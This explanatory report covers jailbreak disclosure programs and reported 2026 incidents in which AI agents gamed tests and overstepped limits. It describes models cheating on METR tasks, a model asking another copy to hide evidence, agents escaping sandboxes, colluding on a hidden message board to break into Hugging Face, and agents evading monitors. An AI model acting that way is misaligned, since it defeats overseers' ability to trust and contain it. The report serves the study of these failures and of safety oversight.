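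Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programs they have. They also tried two of Google's feedback tools. A thumbs-down button with a choice of labels produced no acknowledgement, and a form for legal complaints came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had room to explain how the jailbreak worked, which an engineer would need to know.

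Even organizations with good contacts have trouble getting companies to act on their findings. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies listen to it but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own schedule for repairs and don't promise to act. The companies also rate the severity of reports on scales they mostly keep secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies have reason to rate problems as less severe, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

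They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, since a written record of a known danger could later help prove negligence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this fear could discourage developers from documenting risks. This motive is plausible, but nothing in the xAI case shows that it explains the silence there. The sender would also have received only an automatic reply if the inbox was understaffed, or if a team read the message, fixed the problem and never wrote back.

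The companies have good answers to some of the criticism. Google does provide a way to report content. OpenAI reviews serious cases individually and runs private contests. NDAs prevent a researcher from publishing a working method before the developer can block it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is a serious risk. They object to how much the agreements cover. Anthropic's weapons-related program forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. A researcher whose method also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

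Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the issue, since FAR.AI does this kind of testing and they propose new institutions to handle it. However, they quote the exclusions and secrecy clauses directly from the companies, so that part of their case doesn't depend on their judgment.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak report reached the US government. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

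The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified a number of software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. According to the fuller text in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

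Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Fortune (2026) quoted the head of a cybersecurity company, who had seen the findings, as saying that the research wasn't aimed at offensive use. The government's explanation was much shorter. When it lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Most of the public description of the jailbreak therefore comes from Anthropic, which had to defend itself.

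The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon first took its findings to Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed wider concerns about the most advanced models with officials. The Pentagon had also recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after public arguments over surveillance and autonomous weapons. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request suggests officials were concerned about what new models can do, whether or not anyone had jailbroken them.

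Anthropic and the government agreed on a repair in less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The speed is evidence against Google's view that such repairs take long-term work, at least for a single technique. However, the classifier now interrupts harmless programming work more often.

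Anthropic regards the reported behavior as borderline because its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to be more certain of catching the dangerous ones. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than ever before. Getting a harmless request in this margin past the filters still counts as a jailbreak. Suppose one company blocks 100 kinds of request and another blocks 50, and the same 40 are dangerous in both cases. A user who gets one of the first company's other 60 kinds past its filter has jailbroken its model, even though the second company allows many of those requests. A simple count of jailbreaks would therefore make the more cautious company look worse.

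### A scale for severity

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each step is supposed to be several times more serious than the one before. Reviewers add up scores on four questions:

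- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many different tasks or targets does the same method work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much work does it take to turn the method into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the method?

The total sets a minimum rating. Reviewers can raise it, for example if no fix is possible soon, but they can't lower it. This limits a company's ability to downplay an embarrassing finding, though its own staff may still choose the four scores.

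If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated much higher than one that leads a model to find it today, when every scanner detects it, even though the model's behavior would be the same. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the Amazon report would probably have rated CJS-0 under this rule.

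Rating a jailbreak by how much the model's answer adds to an attacker's abilities is a sensible way to decide what to fix most urgently. But a developer's rule can fail completely even when the answer gives an attacker nothing new, and the rating doesn't capture that. As competing models improve, the same failure will rate lower even if nobody has fixed it. The effect would be worse if reviewers counted what other companies' models do after a jailbreak, since every company could then use the others' failures to justify a lower rating for its own. According to Anthropic, its published tests avoided this, at least for finding the vulnerabilities, because the other models needed no bypass.

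### Did pressure or severity open the channel?

On 30 June, in the post that announced the end of the controls, Anthropic launched a public channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, to collect cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The Record called it a bug bounty, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it pays nothing. They praise its openness and contrast it with the programs for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons.

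| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, weapons-related | Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment | Up to $50,000 | Bounty | None |
| Publishing a finding | Only with consent | Only with consent, even after a fix | Once both sides have agreed on timing |
| Telling other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

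Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the two Anthropic programs differ because of outside pressure and "not the severity of the risk". Anthropic says that Amazon's report exposed no ability unique to its models, so the severity of that finding can't explain the new channel. The timing also supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave, because Anthropic believed before the order that Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model but opened the channel only afterwards.

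Severity may still explain part of the difference. A software company can patch a flaw once it knows about it, so sharing the finding usually helps defenders. But nobody can quickly protect people against a new pathogen, and published instructions can't be withdrawn. This is a strong reason to keep prompts and answers about weapons secret, but it doesn't justify a ban on mentioning that a jailbreak existed after the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an agreement that would separate the two.

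Severity also seems to have influenced spending. OpenAI doubled its biology reward without any known government order about biology. This limited evidence suggests that the danger of a subject helps determine whether a company will pay for reports, while outside pressure helps determine how open the process is. If a company started an open channel for weapons-related jailbreaks without a crisis, that would be good evidence against the claim about outside pressure. If other companies open cyber channels only after trouble of their own, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's explanation will look stronger.

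### One form for every label

A shared reporting system could reduce the effect of each company's categories. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) announced a paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy who wanted better protection for outside researchers and a common way to report flaws. Some of the same people released a working demonstration, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026, the day Fable 5 returned. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain how it works in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

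The form uses the reporter's first answers to classify the problem as a vulnerability or an incident, so reporters don't have to decide this themselves. It then shows only the fields that apply, of which six are compulsory and up to 30 are optional. A single report can go to several developers, to security coordinators and to public incident databases. This matters for jailbreaks because a method that works on one model often works on others, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more.

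*FLARE-AI* (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems before building its own form. Many developers had several inboxes for different kinds of report, and even experienced researchers often didn't know which to use. Organizations asked for different information and categorized harms differently. The paper adds that recipients rarely pass reports on to others.

One place to report a jailbreak is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws among competing companies since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review reports and, if warranted, contact every affected company. They can also give a flaw a public identification number. Reporting to the center would help most in a case like Barton-Cooper's, since it would have a record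 of the report even if the company never replied.

When FLARE-AI was released, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, and no developer was required to act on a report. Reporters don't have to choose a label when they fill out the form, but the company that receives the report still decides which team handles it. If the company's rules treat jailbreaks as a content problem, a better-written report may end up in the same queue as before.

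### Gaps in reporting and gaps in explanation

The gaps in reporting are well documented, because companies publish their rules on scope and researchers have quoted the secrecy clauses. It is much harder to find out what happens to a report once a company accepts it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want public figures on how many jailbreaks each developer receives, how serious they are and how long repairs take. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell a company that repairs everything in a week from one that files reports without acting on them. The incident laws discussed earlier don't require such figures, and none of them requires a company to report a jailbreak until harm follows.

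There is weaker evidence that companies taking this route also neglected research on why rules fail to hold. Success rates and bounties do favor working attacks over explanations. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak for biology can earn $50,000 from OpenAI, but the published terms include no reward for showing which of the four causes in the table above was responsible. However, Wei and co-authors studied the question early, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call included jailbreaks that reveal how well training instills a rule. Others have since studied how to keep a model in its assistant character. There are many more papers on attacks and defenses, so the share of research on causes may be small, but nobody has measured it, so the claim that companies have neglected it remains an inference.

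The way companies now protect their models could make it easier to ignore whether jailbreaks are a capability or an alignment problem. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a dangerous request before Fable 5 answers, which probably prevents more harm than spending the same few weeks on further training would have. But as the filters improve, it becomes harder to tell from a test of the whole product whether the model itself would have refused. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, so its safety depends more on the model's own training and on Anthropic's choice of whom to trust with it.

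## Reward hacking and unauthorized actions by AI agents

AI agents sometimes break their developers' rules on ordinary assignments, even when no user is trying to jailbreak them. Many of these cases begin with reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task's measure without achieving the task's purpose. In 2026, agents trying to beat a test broke into other organizations' computers. Their developers then had to decide whether to blame the test, the barriers around it or the model.

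### Three labels for one shortcut

Suppose the coding agent from the payment-form example can't repair the form, so it writes code that recognizes the automatic test and returns the expected result. The test passes, but customers still can't pay. The test's maintainer would see a loophole and close it. The team that sells the agent would see a quality defect, because its customer has received code that doesn't work. An alignment researcher would ask why the agent put the test ahead of the customer.

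When the same agent falsely reported that its tests had passed, there were four competing explanations, and a check could help single one out. Here all three descriptions are true. This makes it easier to pick a label for convenience, because whoever closes the loophole can truthfully say they fixed something, even though the agent will come across others.

Companies use all of these labels. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports reward hacking under alignment. Anthropic has given much of the work on it to teams that check the quality of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. For outside evaluators, reward hacking is also a scoring problem.

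### How cheating changes a capability score

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. Its test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time and calls it the model's 50% time horizon. The length is the time a person would need. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it doesn't mean that the model can run for that long. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to the results, which one can write as

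p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

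| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A small example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, which suggests a horizon below 16 hours. If METR drops the five cheating runs, the rate is three out of five, or 60%, which suggests a horizon above 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%.

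Each way of scoring runs where a model cheats affects the capability estimate. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task properly. Dropping those runs probably overrates it, because a model is more likely to look for a shortcut when it is stuck, so the dropped runs are mostly hard cases. Counting cheating as success measures a different skill from the one the task was meant to test.

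METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. The estimate above 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. Dropping the runs left several of the most informative long tasks without data, so the upper limit of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The lowest figure has the narrowest interval, but it depends on METR having caught the cheating. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the cheating rate may be due to the test.

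METR wanted to know, among other things, whether Sol could automate AI research, which would have put it in the Critical category of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It concluded that Sol could not. Because a fault in the model's behavior had made an independent measurement of its capability unreliable, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

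OpenAI had noticed and shared several cases of misconduct by Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR also warned that a future model with a much cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's ability to notice such tendencies depended on how much of its agents' activity it was watching. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents, some running on Sol, broke into Hugging Face during evaluations that the company's monitors of model reasoning didn't cover.

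### Is it safe to treat reward hacking as a local bug?

A developer that finds a loophole in a training task can simply repair the task if the model has learned only a trick that works there. Anthropic researchers tested that assumption in a paper published in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production and that were open to cheating.

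The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it about its goals, about half of its answers contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. As a coding agent working on software for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

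Preventing the cheating worked, and so did more varied safety training. A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. This was probably because cheating no longer counted as breaking a rule, so rewarding it didn't encourage rule-breaking in general. An alignment team could call this a success, but a quality team would still have a model that writes code to fool tests.

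One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers had told the model how to cheat. Anthropic has since run a version that is closer to ordinary training, though it isn't an independent replication. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company trained a large model on 80 of its real environments. Models had cheated in some of them during earlier training, and reviewers had found loopholes in the rest. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models misbehaved to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

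The model could cheat in all 80 environments, a much higher share than in normal training. In the spring, Anthropic had found problems in just over 10% of its production environments, and some of those were broken rather than open to cheating. Another AI model also simulated the tools, so the results show what the trained model would attempt in a simulation. Anthropic believes that its investment in checking environments is a major reason its released models behave better. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare them with a model trained on a normal mixture with the faulty tasks left in.

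Given the two experiments, it is still risky to treat reward hacking as a series of separate bugs. If a developer finds a loophole after the model has learned to use it, fixing the task doesn't undo what the model learned. Anthropic seems to have acted on this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. The model had been addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding unnecessary caveats to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a version that predated this behavior.

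Anthropic has also found it hard to catch every loophole. It didn't notice Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use longer. So whatever their team is called, the people who do quality control on training tasks are also doing some of the company's most important alignment work.

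### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks, when agents got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first said that the models had acted only to solve the evaluation, without malicious intent. Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered the break-in cheating.

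The reports published on 26 August make that suggestion hard to defend. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to the section on reasoning, which Redwood Research published, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely limited what they did. A few declined to take part, but none of them alerted a human.

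Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the software flaw they had to use couldn't produce the required answer. They worked out the answers another way, but reasoned as if an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

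OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames both the models and the company's own precautions. It identifies four patterns of misalignment:

- reward hacking;
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible;
- unauthorized communication;
- the adoption of goals from other agents.

During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common and that training had then reinforced it. But OpenAI also hadn't given these evaluations the safeguards that protect its customers, and agents had exploited unknown software flaws to get past the isolation. If its monitors of model reasoning had been running, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

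In the same evaluation, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Even this may not always be enough at scale. If one run in 1,000 looks for a way out, a company that launches 20,000 runs should expect about 20 attempts. Better instructions that make attempts 100 times rarer would lower the expected number to 0.2, which still leaves an 18% chance of at least one. This calculation assumes that runs are independent, but at OpenAI they weren't, since one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others through the message board.

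The test itself also needed checking. OpenAI says none of its models had ever answered 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) correctly. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. If both figures are right and refer to the same tasks, models had already earned credit on at least 70 impossible tasks, presumably through shortcuts. Some earlier scores would then have overstated what the models could do, well before anyone noticed a break-in.

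### How a security repair missed the behavior

OpenAI's report also describes an earlier response to the same behavior, the best-documented case in which routing left part of a failure unexamined. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy traffic from agents brought down an internal service, and the company opened a security incident. The security team blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Evaluations resumed, and within days agents had created a new board.

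According to OpenAI, the people who led the response in July didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. They treated the incident as an outage and a security hole, which was reasonable given what they knew, and apparently nobody in that response was responsible for finding out why agents were writing to one another. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that noticed the behavior in May had reported it, or under what label, so poor communication may have been as much at fault as miscategorizing the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company failed to act on.

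OpenAI now alerts its safety, security and research teams together when its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can do this before anyone decides whether the agent has exposed a security flaw or an alignment problem.

### Anthropic's breaches during tests

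On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside organization had mistakenly left an internet connection open in its test environment. The models were told they had no internet access, and in one case a fictional target had the same name as a real website. The misconfigured test could therefore explain much of what happened, because a model might mistake a real system for part of the simulation.

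Anthropic nevertheless blamed the models as well as the operational security. It thinks they may have engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence of a real connection in a way that let them keep believing it was simulated. It also thinks they were reckless, meaning willing to cause harm to solve a narrow task. Both diagnoses are preliminary. Anthropic hadn't yet established how far the models had recognized that the systems were real, and it was rerunning the models with small changes to the environment to find out.

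Another incident makes configuration error alone less convincing as a general explanation. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the Institute had deliberately given it internet access. A connection left open by mistake therefore can't explain this incident. The tests differed in other ways, however, so this doesn't prove that the same tendency was at work in all of them.

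The table compares these cases with the second escape at OpenAI, in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

| Incident in 2026 | What the developer blamed | What outsiders have examined | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face (July) | Model behavior, software flaws, missing monitoring, slow escalation | Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and that impossible tasks encouraged cheating | Stronger isolation, compulsory monitoring, training that rewards stopping safely |
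| Claude's three breaches (disclosed in July) | Test configuration, operational security, motivated reasoning, recklessness | METR began an investigation | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, rules for outside testers, more checks of training tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5 at the AI Security Institute (August) | The same two behaviors; access was intentional | The Institute reported the incident itself | The same measures |
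| OpenAI's research model (September) | Configuration error | No published review of this incident | Training environments without internet access, software repairs, better monitoring |

Anthropic's rules for outside testers cover details that an alignment team could easily overlook. Testers must confirm that a task has a solution, because agents tend to look for workarounds when it doesn't. They must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A model that discovers a claim is false has some reason to doubt the rest of what the tester said.

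### Pauses, transfers and a shelved release

Both companies stopped work because of these problems. The conditions for restarting show what they wanted to repair.

| Period in 2026 | What stopped | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| April, about a month | Changes to Anthropic's training environments | Anthropic rebuilt its review process and recertified repaired environments |
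| April to early summer | Most new Anthropic product features | Each reassigned team met strict exit criteria |
| After the July incidents, several weeks | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Anthropic installed a new monitor; some environments still needed manual review |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | OpenAI strengthened and tested the security of its research systems |
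| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned training run | OpenAI checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment |
| 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI repaired weaknesses that its own agents had found |

The largest known transfer of staff came in early April, before the July incidents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the move in its account of the company's response to the incidents, but Anthropic attributes it to the growing use of agents inside the company and the risk that attackers would target Mythos. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside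 organizations, where the breaches occurred.

OpenAI also redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but hasn't said how many people went to each. Neither company has published figures that would let outsiders compare its spending on containment with its spending on the causes of the behavior. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of inference, the work of running a trained model. A recurring cost that large gives a company a good reason to want models that need less monitoring.

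Most of the restart conditions concern security and monitoring. Anthropic's freeze in April is an important exception, because faulty environments can teach a model to cheat. OpenAI's condition for its largest run also included evidence of alignment, though OpenAI published no threshold. GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly overstepped its limits in internal tests, is still the clearest case of a model's behavior stopping a product. More secure sandboxes would have done little to make it ready for customers, because they give agents access to their own files and accounts.

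OpenAI had already temporarily withdrawn a model because of its behavior in a smaller case. In July, it described an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

### What a containment fix leaves unexamined

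OpenAI's response in September focused on containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes environments cut off from the internet and agents that tried to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which OpenAI says it repaired. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI also said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while evading its monitors.

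Containing models is valuable work, and a company needs to do it even if it misunderstands why its models try to escape. But a contained model may still be just as willing to escape. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the repairs.

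Some unauthorized actions don't involve an escape. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agents had permission to read the site. Cutting off their internet access would have prevented the posting, but that wouldn't work for customers who want an agent to do research online, so the agent has to keep to its task even when nothing blocks it from doing more.

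Monitoring can also make the underlying behavior harder to study. If training penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it modified its new monitor for training environments to avoid this incentive. OpenAI avoids training against its models' written reasoning for a similar reason. This helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

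### What an alignment explanation leaves unexamined in the test

An alignment label can also end an investigation too early. If OpenAI had concluded only that its models were prone to cheating, it might have trained them to give up sooner and left the next model with the same impossible tasks, mistaken scores and unmonitored evaluations. Anthropic would have learned little if it had blamed the models' recklessness and ignored a prompt that gave them false information.

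Removing every impossible task would hide how agents handle them, and customers also give agents tasks that can't be done. A better test would keep some of these tasks, mark them in advance, and reward an agent that reports the problem and stops. OpenAI says it is expanding this kind of grading. The evaluator could also report results on these tasks separately, so that they don't lower the agent's capability score.

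A company could use reruns like Keeta's to measure how much the test influences a model's behavior, by giving the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without clear limits in the prompt. Finding out where the tendency came from requires access to training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behavior and, in the most thorough studies, remove parts of the data to see whether the behavior changes.

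Outsiders have seldom had such access. OpenAI defined the scope of the Hugging Face investigation with Wijk and colleagues, which excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and what repairs were planned. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that its analysis misled them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

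In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and they can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator based inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued that such reviewers shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

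Even good access may come too late to study the model that matters most. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one internal research model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to research, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it, and OpenAI says its own researchers couldn't either. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but while the model remains closed to research, nobody can test whether it still tries to break out when given a solvable task or a clear instruction to stop.
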